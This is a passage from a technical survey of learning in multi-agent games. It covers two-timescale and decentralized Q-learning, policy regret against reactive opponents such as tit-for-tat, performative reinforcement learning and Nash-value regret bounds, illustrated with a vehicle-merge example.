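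In 1990, Anne Condon studied games where only one player acts in each state. She showed that play can cycle forever if both players compute best responses in every episode, but that it converges if one player best-responds while the other improves its policy by a standard single-agent method. Play can also cycle when both players take ordinary gradient steps at equal rates.

Daskalakis and colleagues' claim that the two-timescale rule is necessary applies to the plain gradient method. They also simulated small games with the extragradient method, in which each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient there, and uses it to take the real step from the starting point. This converged with a step size of 0.01 for both players, but they left open whether it always does.

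### Different speeds inside each agent

In many results described as two-timescale, all the agents run the same algorithm and each updates some of its own quantities faster than the rest, so no agent is the slow one. Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, designed such an algorithm for games without a fixed end, where a reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times as much as one now and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

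Each agent keeps an estimate q(s, a) of what its own action a is worth in state s, and an estimate v(s) of what the state is worth. After receiving reward r and moving to state s′, it updates both:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + η_f × [r + γv(s′) − q(s, a)]

v(s) ← v(s) + η_s × [average of q(s, ·) under the agent's current policy − v(s)]

The agent's policy is a smoothed best response to q. If v were fixed, each state would be a separate one-shot game with payoffs r + γv(s′). Because v changes slowly, the agents have time to learn that game before its payoffs shift much, and v then moves towards the value of the game they have learned.

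An agent can do all this without seeing the opponent's actions or even knowing that it has an opponent. If both agents use the algorithm, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. If the opponent does something else but eventually settles on a policy, the agent converges to a best response to that policy.

This design avoids having to choose which agent should be slow. But the policies follow q, so they change on the fast timescale, and the opponent's policy may change as quickly as the learner's. Only the payoffs of the one-shot games stay nearly fixed. Convergence then depends on the zero-sum payoffs and on how the opponent learns, so this result does not support the assumption that other agents drift slowly.

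Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues (2022) reverse the order in *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games*, where agents update their q-estimates quickly and their policies slowly. Their result does rely on slow drift. In a Markov potential game, there is a single function of everyone's policies, called the potential, that changes by exactly as much as an agent's own expected reward when that agent alone changes its policy. The simplest case is a team whose members share one reward.

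In each step, every agent moves its policy slightly towards the action with the highest q-estimate in the current state. Since all the policies move slowly, the estimates stay close to the true values for the current policies. The potential then rises until the policies reach a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that the policies converge to the set of equilibria with probability 1. They give no convergence rate, and the equilibrium need not be the best one for the team.

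In other work, each agent updates some quantities faster than others. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) updates estimates of what each action is worth fastest, the policy more slowly, and estimates of what each state is worth slowest. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) uses this difference in speed to derive equations for how policies evolve, assuming that the value estimates have already settled.

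Early convergence proofs for these methods did not establish how many samples they need. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did so in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*. Both players in their algorithm hold their state values fixed during an inner loop, learn to play the resulting one-shot games, and then update the values. The number of samples grows like 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 with constants dropped, whereas the accuracy term for the slow and fast players is 10^25.

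The two figures measure different things, though. The players in this algorithm always keep some randomness in their actions, which leaves a bias that more samples don't remove. When there is only one state, the policies and the q-estimates don't need separate timescales, and their step sizes differ only by a constant factor.

*Two-Timescale Q-Learning with Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2023), by the same five authors, covers games with too many states to list in a table. Each player quickly fits one set of parameters to its observations. A second set, which determines how the player acts, slowly follows the first. When the estimates are linear in known features, and under some further assumptions, the number of samples needed to approach an equilibrium is polynomial. The guarantee applies to the final policies rather than to an average over the run.

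### When the two agents' step sizes differ

Two agents with different owners may choose different step sizes even if both use an algorithm with two internal speeds. Sayin and Cetiner (2021), in *On the Heterogeneity of Independent Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, worked out how much difference in step sizes one such algorithm tolerates.

The algorithm builds on fictitious play, in which each agent keeps a running average of the opponent's past actions and best-responds to it. Here each agent does this separately in each state, and it updates its estimates of long-run payoffs more slowly than its averages of the opponent's actions. Unlike in the algorithm of Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, the agents see each other's actions and know the game's rewards and next-state probabilities.

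Let d₁ be the ratio of the smaller to the larger of the two agents' step sizes for estimating the opponent's play, and let d₂ be the same ratio for estimating payoffs. Both ratios are between 0 and 1, and equal 1 when the agents learn equally fast. Sayin and Cetiner prove that learning converges to an equilibrium if γ is below d₁ × d₂.

The condition arises because each agent updates its payoff estimates separately. One agent's estimated gain no longer equals the other's estimated loss, so the one-shot games they are learning are not exactly zero-sum. Unequal step sizes make the mismatch worse, but a low discount factor limits it because estimates of future rewards count for less.

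In the numerical example, the ratios are 0.9 and 0.95, so their product is 0.855, and the discount factor is 0.8. Both players' value estimates converge as predicted. Because the example satisfies the theorem's condition, it doesn't show what happens when the condition isn't met, and the theorem doesn't imply that learning fails in that case.

The condition is still strict for agents that plan far ahead. With γ = 0.99, each ratio has to be about 0.995 or higher if the two are equal. If one agent learns half as fast on both counts, γ has to be below 0.25. If γ is the chance that the game continues after each round, such a game lasts less than one and a third rounds on average. When the game has only one state and the agents care only about the current round, any fixed ratio above zero will do.

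The theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues relies on a large gap between the players' learning speeds, but the guarantee for Sayin and Cetiner's fictitious play doesn't cover such a gap. An owner therefore can't make a system safer just by slowing one agent down, because the right ratio of speeds depends on the algorithms that both agents run.

### Freezing policies in phases

Agents can also alternate between learning and changing their policies. In Arslan and Yüksel's *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (2015), all agents keep their policies constant for a long phase, apart from occasional experiments. Each agent therefore faces an almost fixed MDP and can learn its Q-values by standard single-agent methods. At the end of the phase, the agents may change their policies before the next one begins.

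Accurate Q-values alone aren't enough, because the agents may all respond at once. If both vehicles at the merge have the same rewards and start by waiting, each learns that the other yields, so both switch to Go. In the next phase, each learns that the other never yields, so both go back to waiting.

The remedy is inertia, meaning that an agent sometimes keeps its old policy even though it has found a better one. If each vehicle keeps its policy with probability one half, then after each phase there is a one-half chance that exactly one of them switches. One then goes while the other waits, and neither can do better by switching. The chance that both are still going or both still waiting after ten phases is about one in a thousand.

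This works in weakly acyclic games, where from any starting point some sequence of improvements by one agent at a time leads to an equilibrium. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) lists teams and Markov potential games with finitely many states as examples. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) points out that the original scheme doesn't guarantee that a team reaches the best equilibrium, and proposes an algorithm that does.

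The original phases also begin and end at the same time for all players. Sayin and Cetiner object that this coordination may not be in the players' interests.

### Who gets to be fast

An organisation that trains all the agents can choose their step sizes, but agents with different owners have nobody to do that. Daskalakis and colleagues acknowledge that their players need "a very small amount of a-priori coordination" to decide who is fast, and therefore don't call them fully independent. Chen and colleagues, in their finite-sample paper, criticise methods that give agents different speeds for the same reason.

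Having each agent learn at both speeds doesn't always avoid the problem. Maheshwari and colleagues let agents use different step sizes within fixed ratios, but require each agent's policy steps to become negligible relative to every other agent's estimation steps. An agent can check this only if it knows how the others are learning.

Suppose both owners believe theirs is the fast agent, and both use a step size of 0.1. Each owner treats the other's agent as nearly fixed, but the lag bound is 1 and the two-timescale theorem doesn't apply to either agent. Raising one agent's step size doesn't help for long, because the other owner can do the same, and larger steps make both agents noisier. If both owners choose 0.001 instead, the bound is still 1, and any cycle just takes longer.

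A slow learner also loses more while it adapts. If an agent has to change one probability from 0 to 1, and its loss falls evenly from 0.5 a round to zero as it does so, it loses about 2.5 in total with moves of 0.1 a round and about 250 with moves of 0.001. The theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues limits the slow player's losses, since a policy with a good worst case can't do badly against the actual opponent. But the limit is an average of ε per episode over a run whose length grows like 1/ε^12.5. An owner who expects to operate for a few thousand rounds could lose to a faster rival in all of them.

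In some games, though, the slow agent does better. If one vehicle at the merge always goes and changes very slowly, a fast-learning vehicle will learn to wait. The slow one then earns 1 a round and the fast one 0.4. Each owner would therefore prefer a slow vehicle that already goes, but if both have one, neither yields and both earn nothing.

Defenders of the assumption can reply that the designer of a shared platform can build in the learning speeds, or a regulator can set an update schedule, instead of leaving the speeds to the agents' owners. For example, a marketplace could allow pricing programs to change their policies only once a week, or give different groups of sellers different update days.

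Making the other agents change slowly is a good answer where somebody has the authority to impose it, and that authority can also be used to fix when they change. Suppose there are a million rounds with payoffs between 0 and 1, and the other agents may change policy only every 10,000 rounds. A learner that knows this schedule can discard its old data exactly when a change may occur. Ignoring constants, it loses about 0.01 per round, whereas the variation-budget formula would give a loss of about 0.05 per round if the learner knew only that the total drift was at most 100.

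A rule about step sizes would be hard to enforce, because the same step size can produce small or large changes in behaviour depending on the algorithm. Frozen policies are easier to check, since an inspector can compare the program at the start and end of the freeze. But a program with frozen parameters can still adapt if it remembers recent rounds and acts on them, so the rule would have to cover memory as well. The slow agents would also have to keep their old policies whenever demand or costs changed between updates. A schedule is therefore easiest to defend on a platform where conditions are stable and one operator can see every program.

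## The case for modelling other agents as reacting, not drifting

A variation budget adds up the differences between consecutive induced MDPs in the actual run. It doesn't measure how different those MDPs would have been if the learner had followed another policy. Slowing the other agents down, or freezing their policies for a while, doesn't remove this limitation.

In the notation of policy regret, the budget depends on fₜ(π₁, …, πₜ), the other agents' response to the policies the learner used. To evaluate a different policy π, the learner needs fₜ(π, …, π), their response if it had used π in every round. A small budget doesn't limit the distance between these two responses, since the other agents may be keeping their behaviour fixed only because the learner is keeping its policy fixed.

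### Defecting against tit-for-tat

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the other player earns nothing. In the iterated version, they play many rounds. A well-known strategy for this version is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous action.

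A learner that always defects against tit-for-tat earns 1 in the first round and 0.2 in every later one. The opponent changes its behaviour once, after the first round. This lowers the reward for defecting by 0.8 and the reward for cooperating by 0.6, so the total drift is 0.8 however long the run. External regret and dynamic regret are both zero, because defecting was the best reply to the opponent's action in every round. Yet the learner earns 200.8 over 1,000 rounds, but would have earned 600 by always cooperating. Cooperating lowers its reward by at most 0.4 in the current round, but makes the opponent cooperate in the next, which raises the learner's reward in that round by at least 0.6.

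Any algorithm with sublinear external regret also ends up defecting in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. Each time the learner cooperates, it earns at least 0.2 less than it would have by defecting in that round, so its external regret is at least 0.2 times the number of rounds in which it cooperated. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn three times as much as they would from mutual defection, yet each has an external regret of 0.4T over T rounds.

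A simple bandit learner doesn't escape this by experimenting. Suppose it cooperates once in the middle of a long series of defections. The opponent is still copying the last defection, so the learner earns 0. In the next round the learner defects again while the opponent copies the cooperation, so the learner earns 1. It earns 1 over the two rounds instead of the 0.4 it would have earned by defecting in both, but a learner that credits each payoff to the action of the same round records 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The experiment also adds 1.6 to the drift, because the opponent switches to cooperation and back.

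### Adding the opponent's memory to the state

A defender of single-agent methods can reasonably reply that the problem was a poor description of the state. Adding the opponent's memory to the state restores a fixed MDP, as it did for the vehicle that responds to the learner's last action. Once the state includes the learner's last action, any standard algorithm can learn that cooperating with tit-for-tat earns a higher return.

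Liu and colleagues give the general construction for repeated games in which behaviour depends on the last M rounds. The state is the list of everyone's actions in those rounds. With two players and two actions each, there are 4^M possible states, which is 4 for M = 1, 1,024 for M = 5 and about a million for M = 10. With two sellers and ten possible prices each, there are already a million at M = 3. The standard regret guarantee for an MDP grows with the square root of the number of states, so a thousand times as many states requires a thousand times as many rounds to guarantee the same average regret. If the learner sets M too low, the state omits rounds that the other agents react to, and their behaviour can again look like drift.

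Even when an opponent remembers only the previous round, the first round can permanently determine its behaviour. Liu and colleagues construct such an opponent for a version of the dilemma with two extra actions, which it uses only in the first round, as signals to itself. In the second round, it copies the learner's first action after one signal and does the opposite after the other. From the third round on, it repeats its own previous action. It can choose the signal so that the learner has at least an even chance of facing permanent defection. Adding the previous round to the state produces a fixed MDP here, but the learner can never get back from the bad states to the good ones.

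### Opponents that respond to whole policies

Some opponents react to the learner's policy itself, like the citizens in the tax example of Nguyen-Tang and Arora. In their Markov games, the learner sees the opponent's actions but doesn't know the response functions fₜ. The opponent may always pick the most damaging reply, in which case the benchmark in policy regret is the value of a Nash equilibrium.

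No learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. In the proof, the opponent keeps the learner's rewards low forever if the learner's policy in the first episode is the one it was most likely to choose, and high forever otherwise. A learner could make this punishment unlikely by choosing its first policy at random from a large set, but the opponent could then punish half of the set instead of a single policy. External regret can still be zero, because the learner can do as well as any policy could against an opponent that is already punishing it.

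An opponent that changes its response rule between episodes prevents efficient learning even if it has no memory and ignores the learner. In the construction that shows this, the opponent uses one of L policies in each episode without revealing which. The game has SA + S states and the learner has A actions. Policy regret is then at least of order √(T(SA/L)^L). With S, A and L all equal to 10 and constants dropped, that is 100,000√T, so it takes a trillion episodes to bring the average regret per episode down to 0.1. The difficulty comes from the opponent's repeated policy switches, which a sublinear variation budget would rule out.

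Even if the opponent's rule never changes and depends only on the learner's current policy, learning can be infeasible. The opponent may reward one particular policy and respond identically to all the others, so the learner has to try policies one by one. With two actions, ten states and five steps per episode, there are 2^50 deterministic policies, or about 10^15. Seeing the opponent's full policy after every episode wouldn't help, because the opponent responds to every wrong guess in the same way.

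Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore assume that the opponent is consistent. If two sequences of learner policies agree at some state and step, a consistent opponent responds to both in the same way at that state and step, even if the sequences differ everywhere else. The learner then needs to find out only one response for each combination of step, state and its own action, or 5 × 10 × 2 = 100 responses in the example.

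Their algorithm for an opponent that responds only to the current policy keeps a set of plausible opponent behaviours for each combination, based on the actions seen so far. It then chooses a policy by optimism, assuming the most favourable of these behaviours. With B actions for the opponent, the policy regret is of order

H³S²AB + √(H⁵SA²BT)

apart from logarithmic factors. For B = 2, this comes to 50,000 + 500√T in the example. A learner can't lose more than 5 per episode, so with constants dropped the bound becomes informative after about 26,000 episodes. No variation budget appears in it. The opponent may change its policy completely from one episode to the next, as long as the change is a response to a change by the learner.

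If the opponent remembers the last m policies, it is still partly responding to old policies for up to m − 1 episodes after every switch. A modified algorithm keeps each policy for a long block and discards its first m − 1 episodes. Its regret also grows like √T, but the bound gets worse if some states and actions can be reached only with very small probability. Nguyen-Tang and Arora suspect this is unavoidable but have no proof. The theorems limit the number of episodes but not the computing time, and Nguyen-Tang and Arora acknowledge that these algorithms choose a policy by searching the whole set, which has 10^15 members in the example.

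Their argument that consistency is natural for self-interested opponents is hard to accept for games with more than one step. Suppose another driver chooses between two roads, one of which leads to a merge where the learner may or may not let it in. Two learner policies can agree at the fork and differ only at the merge. A driver that plans ahead will take a different road in response to each policy, so it isn't consistent. The guarantee extends to approximately consistent opponents, but a deviation of size ζ adds a loss of order ζ in every episode.

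*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* extends the √T result to games in which the players see only signals about the state. The opponent again has a fixed rule and remembers m policies, but the paper replaces consistency with a smoothness condition. At each step the opponent forms an expectation of the learner's current action from what it has seen in the episode, and its own behaviour may change by at most L times the change in that expectation. A driver that yields once the learner seems more than 40 per cent likely to go breaks this condition for every L. The driver at the fork also breaks it, because the expectation covers only the current step.

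The learner must also be able to distinguish different game dynamics using short sequences of signals. Its algorithm uses one policy for up to 2 episodes, the next for up to 4, then 8 and so on, with a warm-up of m − 1 episodes each time. It drops a policy early if the data contradict the model under which the policy looked good. Without this test, one bad choice could last for a fixed share of the run.

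The regret is of order √(d_E T), apart from logarithms and factors such as the episode length. Here d_E is roughly the largest number of policies that can be tried in sequence with each one still able to surprise a learner that has seen the results of all the earlier ones. A matching lower bound shows that the dependence on T and d_E can't be improved. But the opponent in that proof always does the same thing, so the lower bound doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the opponent's reactions. The upper bound is also informative only over long runs. With ten states, two actions and ten signals for each player, episodes of five steps and sequences of two signals, the formula for d_E gives about 20 million, and the upper bound guarantees nothing for the first 100 million episodes.

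### When the reaction rule itself changes

The √T results all require a response rule that never changes. Liu and colleagues drop this requirement for repeated games. In their setting, a strategy gives the probability of each action after every possible history, and players may change strategies from round to round. Repeated policy regret compares the learner's reward with what the best sequence of strategies would have earned. For this comparison, the opponents keep the strategies they had in each round but respond to the history that sequence would have produced. For two tit-for-tat players, this regret is at most 0.4 over the whole run, because a player can gain only by defecting in the last round.

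Without further limits, the benchmark is too strong for any learner. If the opponent in a coin-guessing game always chooses the side the learner is less likely to guess, the learner is wrong at least half the time, while a benchmark that can change strategy every round is always right. The benchmark's total change therefore has to be sublinear in the number of rounds. The benchmark also can't have perfect memory, because a single strategy that counts rounds could guess heads in round 17 and tails in round 18 without ever changing.

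The opponents need imperfect memory too, as the permanent grudge showed, so Liu and colleagues require memory to fade. If two histories share their last k rounds, the probability of any action may differ between them by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^(k+1)), where γ is below 1. For k = 0 this applies to any two histories, so exact tit-for-tat fails the condition because its probability of cooperating drops from 1 to 0 after a defection. The guarantees therefore don't cover the strategy that motivates the measure. A player that follows tit-for-tat but acts at random one round in ten satisfies the condition with γ = 0.95, and cooperating with that player is still worthwhile.

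Minimising repeated policy regret is a non-convex problem, so step-by-step improvement can get stuck. An ideal solver would achieve sublinear regret under these conditions, but it may be impossible to run in practice. Liu and colleagues offer a version that needs less computation because it considers changing the strategy in only one round at a time. They tested it on the stag hunt, where two players earn 1 each if they hunt a stag together and 0.5 each if they both hunt hares, and a player who hunts the stag alone earns 0.1. When both players used the method, they reached the better outcome more often.

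The theorem for this version requires γ to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game. The most responsive noisy tit-for-tat player this allows cooperates about 53 per cent of the time after the learner cooperates and 47 per cent after it defects. Against this player, cooperating would lower the learner's payoff by at least 0.2 immediately and raise it by about 0.05 in the next round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the guarantee therefore covers only opponents that react too weakly to make cooperation worthwhile.

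Another algorithm minimises repeated policy regret directly, but it needs opponents whose strategies change slowly. It uses the last M rounds as the state and works with the long-run frequency of each state and joint action, because the average reward is linear in those frequencies. The frequencies depend partly on the opponents, so after each round the algorithm corrects them towards the strategies the opponents have just used. This correction is a round late, so the total change in the opponents' strategies has to be sublinear in the number of rounds, T. The average regret falls to ε once T is of order Δ_T/ε⁴ or more, where Δ_T is the total change in the opponents' strategies plus that of the benchmark.

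This approach still assumes slow change, but in opponents' rules for reacting rather than in their behaviour. That is a weaker assumption, since a tit-for-tat player can switch actions every round without adding anything to Δ_T. But to make its corrections, the learner must see each opponent's whole strategy, including what the opponent would have done after histories that never occurred, and few sellers show their competitors that. The constants are also enormous. Against the tit-for-tat player with one random round in ten, one factor in the formal bound is about 10^40, so the theorem is informative only for runs too long to be practical.

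The original objection also applies to repeated policy regret, but to strategies instead of actions. An opponent that learns changes its strategy because of what the learner did, but the measure takes the sequence of strategies as given and recomputes only the actions. If a learner's early defections taught an opponent never to trust it again, the measure would treat the loss of trust as if the learner had not caused it.

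### Environments that move towards a response

Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, model this kind of slow adaptation directly. In performative reinforcement learning, deploying a policy changes the MDP, as when people adjust their habits to a recommender system. An earlier model by Mandal and colleagues had the environment respond at once and in full. Rank and colleagues let the new MDP depend on the old one as well:

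Pₜ = 𝒫(πₜ, Pₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)

rₜ = ℛ(πₜ, Pₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁)

They assume that a change in the learner's policy moves the next MDP by at most ι times the size of the change, and that a difference in the previous MDP carries over to the next one multiplied by at most ε. Both ι and ε are below 1. If the learner keeps the same policy, the MDP therefore converges, and its distance from the limiting MDP is multiplied by at most ε each round.

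For a version of the merge, suppose the learner goes with probability p, and the other drivers' probability of yielding, q, moves a tenth of the way towards 0.1 + 0.8p in each round:

q ← 0.9q + 0.1(0.1 + 0.8p)

Here ε is 0.9, and a change in p moves q by 0.08 times as much in the same round.

A model like this can supply the variation budget that other theorists have to assume. Each change in the MDP is at most ε times the previous change plus ι times the learner's latest change of policy. Adding these up over the run gives

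total drift ≤ (first change + ι × the learner's own path length) / (1 − ε)

At the merge, each unit of movement in p causes at most 0.8 units of drift in q. The other agents stop drifting soon after the learner does.

The goal in this work is a performatively stable policy, which is the best policy for the MDP it brings about. A stable policy can still be bad. At the merge, always waiting and always going are both stable, but waiting earns 0.4 a round and going earns 0.9. Always defecting against tit-for-tat is also stable. Always cooperating isn't, because it makes the opponent appear to cooperate unconditionally, and the best reply to such an opponent is to defect.

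The simplest way to look for a stable policy is repeated retraining, in which the learner deploys the best policy for the current MDP after every round. To make retraining converge, Rank and colleagues subtract a penalty of (λ/2) Σ d(s, a)² from the total reward, where d(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The penalty favours policies that spread their visits evenly and prevents small changes in the MDP from causing large changes in the best policy.

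At the merge, the best p with the penalty is 1/2 + (q − 0.4)/(2λ), or the nearest value between 0 and 1 if this falls outside that range. Retraining leads to the same policy from every starting point if λ is above 0.4. With λ = 0.2, a learner that starts by waiting, with q at 0.1, waits for ever. With λ = 1, the learner ends up going with probability 0.58 and earns about 0.50 a round, much less than the 0.9 it would earn by always going.

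The general convergence condition is much harsher. For repeated retraining, λ must be at least of order

S^(5/2) / ((1 − ε)(1 − γ)⁴)

where γ is now the discount factor. With 100 states and both ε and γ at 0.9, that is about 10^10. The total discounted reward is at most 10 if no single reward exceeds 1, so the learner would practically ignore it and just spread its visits. In their experiments, Rank and colleagues used λ = 0.1 and the policies still settled. The condition is therefore sufficient, but it gives little idea of how much penalty a real system needs.

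Delayed retraining keeps each policy for k rounds and then retrains on the latest MDP, which by then is closer to its final state. At the merge with λ = 1, removing 99 per cent of the distance to the stable policy takes 75 rounds and 75 retrainings when retraining every round, but 132 rounds and 6 retrainings when retraining every 22 rounds. For 100 states, 4 actions, ε and γ both at 0.9 and a target distance of 0.1, the general theorems give 128 retrainings for retraining every round and 6 for delayed retraining. The minimum λ for delayed retraining also has an extra factor of ι, which helps if the other agents respond only weakly to the current policy.

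Delayed retraining uses only the data from the last of the k rounds. Rank and colleagues propose a mixed method that uses data from every round, with more samples from later ones. If each round supplies 1.2 times as many samples as the one before and k is 10, the learner needs only about a fifth as many samples from the last round as delayed retraining does. They compared the methods in a grid world where one agent proposes moves and a second agent can override them. Each round, the second agent's policy moved part of the way towards a smoothed best response. Over 20 trials the mixed method settled fastest, both when the second agent moved half of the way and when it moved 15 per cent of the way. They measured settling by the distance from the average of the run's last ten results, which shows how soon the learner stopped changing but not how good its final policy was.

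To find the best policy rather than just a stable one, a learner must discover how the others would respond to policies it isn't using. It can do this directly by deploying each candidate until the response settles. At ε = 0.9, 99 per cent of the response appears within 44 rounds, so testing 100 policies takes 4,400 rounds. Slower adaptation makes it easier for a learner to keep up with the others' behaviour, but it lengthens these tests. At ε = 0.999, each test takes about 4,600 rounds, and all 100 take about 460,000.

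## The case for assuming nothing about the opponent's speed

A learner can rarely check how much the other agents will drift, how large their steps are or what rule they use to respond. It could avoid assumptions about these by using an algorithm whose guarantee holds against any opponent and improves if the opponent is steady. The designer then doesn't need to know the opponent's speed in advance.

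Such algorithms exist for games with a single state. Exp3, the bandit algorithm that Rexp3 restarts, keeps its external regret to about √T no matter how the payoffs change. Games with several steps are harder because the opponent also influences which state comes next.

### Why external regret asks too much

*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies games in which the learner sees the state, its own action and its reward, but never the opponent's action. The paper calls these games unknown, and later papers call them uninformed. Even with unlimited data, the learner can't estimate the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a, b), because they depend on the opponent's unseen action b. If the opponent kept the same policy, the learner could still estimate the MDP induced by that policy, but here the opponent may change its policy every episode.

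Tian and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee low external regret in such games unless the number of episodes is exponential in their length. Their proof uses a game that works like a combination lock. In every episode, the opponent picks at random which of each step's two rooms lies on the winning route, so the room the learner enters is random whatever the learner does. The correct action depends on the room's number and on one digit of a secret binary code that stays fixed throughout the run. The learner gets the higher reward at the end only if it chose correctly at every step.

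The rooms tell the learner nothing about the code, so it has to try whole codes one at a time. With H steps there are 2^H codes, which makes the problem as hard as a bandit problem with 2^H options. Over K episodes, the worst-case external regret is at least of order

min(√(2^H × K), K)

Episodes of 20 steps have about a million possible codes. Ignoring constants, the average regret starts to fall only after a million episodes and takes 100 million to reach 0.1. The benchmark uses the right code from the first episode.

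The opponent in this proof changes its policy in every episode, so its variation budget grows in proportion to K and the drift theorems give no guarantee against it either. The difficulty comes from the opponent's control over the next state. If the next-state probabilities stay fixed and only the rewards change, sublinear external regret is possible even when an adversary picks the rewards.

### What a learner can secure against anyone

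Tian and colleagues therefore lower the benchmark to the minimax value, the highest expected reward that the learner can secure whatever the opponent does:

V* = max over π of min over μ of V(π, μ)

Nash-value regret = Σₖ [V* − V(πₖ, μₖ)]

In a two-player zero-sum game, V* is the learner's expected reward at a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the definition treats all the other players as a single opponent trying to minimize the learner's reward. Tian and colleagues justify this by arguing that the other players may collude, and note that V* in these games is no larger than the learner's expected reward at an equilibrium.

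Their algorithm runs a separate bandit algorithm for each state at each step. With S states per step and A actions for the learner, its Nash-value regret over K episodes of H steps is of order H²(SA)^(1/3)K^(2/3) when K is large, ignoring logarithmic factors. If each episode has 50 steps, with ten states per step and two actions, this bound becomes informative after about 2.5 million episodes, ignoring constants. External regret could stay linear for about 10^15 episodes.

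The bound also doesn't depend on how many actions the opponents have. Five rival sellers who each choose from ten prices have 100,000 joint actions, and an algorithm that kept a separate estimate for each combination would need far more data.

However, the new benchmark can be very easy to meet. At the merge, V* is 0.4, because waiting earns that much whatever the other vehicle does. A learner that always waits therefore has no Nash-value regret, even if the other vehicle yields 90 per cent of the time and going would earn 0.9.

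### Counting only what the opponent did

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, object that the K^(2/3) guarantee does not improve when the opponent never changes, even though the learner then faces an ordinary MDP and could achieve external regret of order √K. (This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues who proposed repeated policy regret.)

Their alternative is empirical Nash-value regret. Its benchmark is again the most that the learner could secure, but against an opponent limited to the policies it actually used during the run. The definition works backwards from the last step. Write E for this empirical value, with E = 0 after the last step. At step h in state s,

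E(h, s) = max over the learner's action probabilities of min over k of the expected value of [r + E(h+1, s′)]

where the opponent acts in state s as it did in episode k. The minimum can pick a different episode for each state, so the benchmark opponent may combine its worst behaviour from many episodes.

Empirical Nash-value regret is never smaller than Nash-value regret, because limiting the opponent can only raise what the learner can secure. It equals external regret if the opponent keeps one policy throughout. At the merge, if the other vehicle yields with probability 0.9 in every round, the benchmark is 0.9, so a learner that always waits has a regret of 0.5 a round by this measure.

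### How epoch V-learning works

The basic algorithm is epoch V-learning, which Mao, Yang and others had designed in 2022 for self-play, where all players run the same method. Like RestartQ-UCB, it starts from optimistic values and groups visits into stretches of growing length. But it stores only the value of each state, V(h, s), and leaves the choice of action to a bandit algorithm that tolerates any sequence of payoffs. For each step and state, it works as follows:

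1. V(h, s) starts at the highest reward still possible, and the bandit algorithm starts by choosing actions uniformly at random.
2. At each visit, the bandit algorithm picks an action. Its payoff is the reward received plus the stored value of the next state, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
3. The visits form epochs, each longer than the one before by a factor of about 1 + η. V(h, s) stays fixed during an epoch.
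4. When an epoch ends, V(h, s) becomes the average of reward plus next value over that epoch, with a bonus for chance error that shrinks like 1/√n after n visits. The bandit algorithm then restarts from scratch.

The learner restarts more often when η is small. There are about (log K)/η epochs, and relearning across all of them adds about √(K/η) to the regret. Increasing η makes the learner rely on old values for longer, because in each epoch it uses the value from the previous one. If all epochs had the same length, the resulting errors would mostly cancel over the run. But each epoch is longer than the last by a fraction η, so about that fraction of the values' total excess over the benchmark remains.

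The excess depends on how far the opponent's behaviour was from its most damaging. Liu and colleagues measure this by C. They take the mixture of the opponent's own policies that would hurt the learner most, and add up the distance between that mixture and the opponent's actual policy over all steps and episodes. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between action probabilities, and C counts it only in states that the learner visits. With other factors dropped, the regret is of order

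ηC + √(K/η)

The two terms are equal at η = K^(1/3)/C^(2/3), where each is (CK)^(1/3). For a million episodes and C equal to K, η is 0.01 and the regret is of order K^(2/3), or 10,000. If C is small, this formula would make η too large, so the proof caps η at 1/H, and the regret is then of order √K.

C measures the spread of the opponent's policies, regardless of how often the opponent switches between them. If the other vehicle yields with probability 0.9 in half of one million rounds and 0.1 in the other half, C is 400,000 whether the probability changes once or every round. The variation budget is 0.8 in the first case and about 800,000 in the second. Because C is the same in both cases, Liu and colleagues add a second measure, L, equal to the number of policy switches plus one.

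The learner knows neither C nor L, so an outer algorithm restarts epoch V-learning when necessary. It begins with η = 1/H, which suits a fixed opponent, and compares the reward its stored values predicted with the reward it received. If the gap is larger than chance would explain against a fixed opponent, the opponent has almost certainly switched, and the algorithm restarts. After four such failures it tries a smaller η, which suits a larger C. If that fails too, it allows 16 more failures before making η smaller still, and so on. The resulting regret is of order

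min(√K + (CK)^(1/3), √(LK))

This theorem assumes that the opponent ignores the learner's past actions, but co-adapting agents react to them. For opponents that react, the terms in √K and √(LK) grow by a factor of the fourth root of the number of states (about 3 for 100 states), because the benchmark then depends on policies the opponent hasn't chosen yet.

### Three opponents at the merge

This example applies the bound to a million rounds at the merge, ignoring constants and logarithms. The second opponent switches ten times between yielding with probability 0.9 and yielding with probability 0.1, spending half the rounds at each. The third switches between the same two values every round.

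| Other vehicle | C | L | √K + (CK)^(1/3) | √(LK) | Benchmark per round | Guaranteed reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.899 |
| Ten switches | 400,000 | 11 | 8,400 | 3,300 | 0.4 | 0.397 |
| Never settles | 400,000 | 1,000,000 | 8,400 | 1,000,000 | 0.4 | 0.392 |

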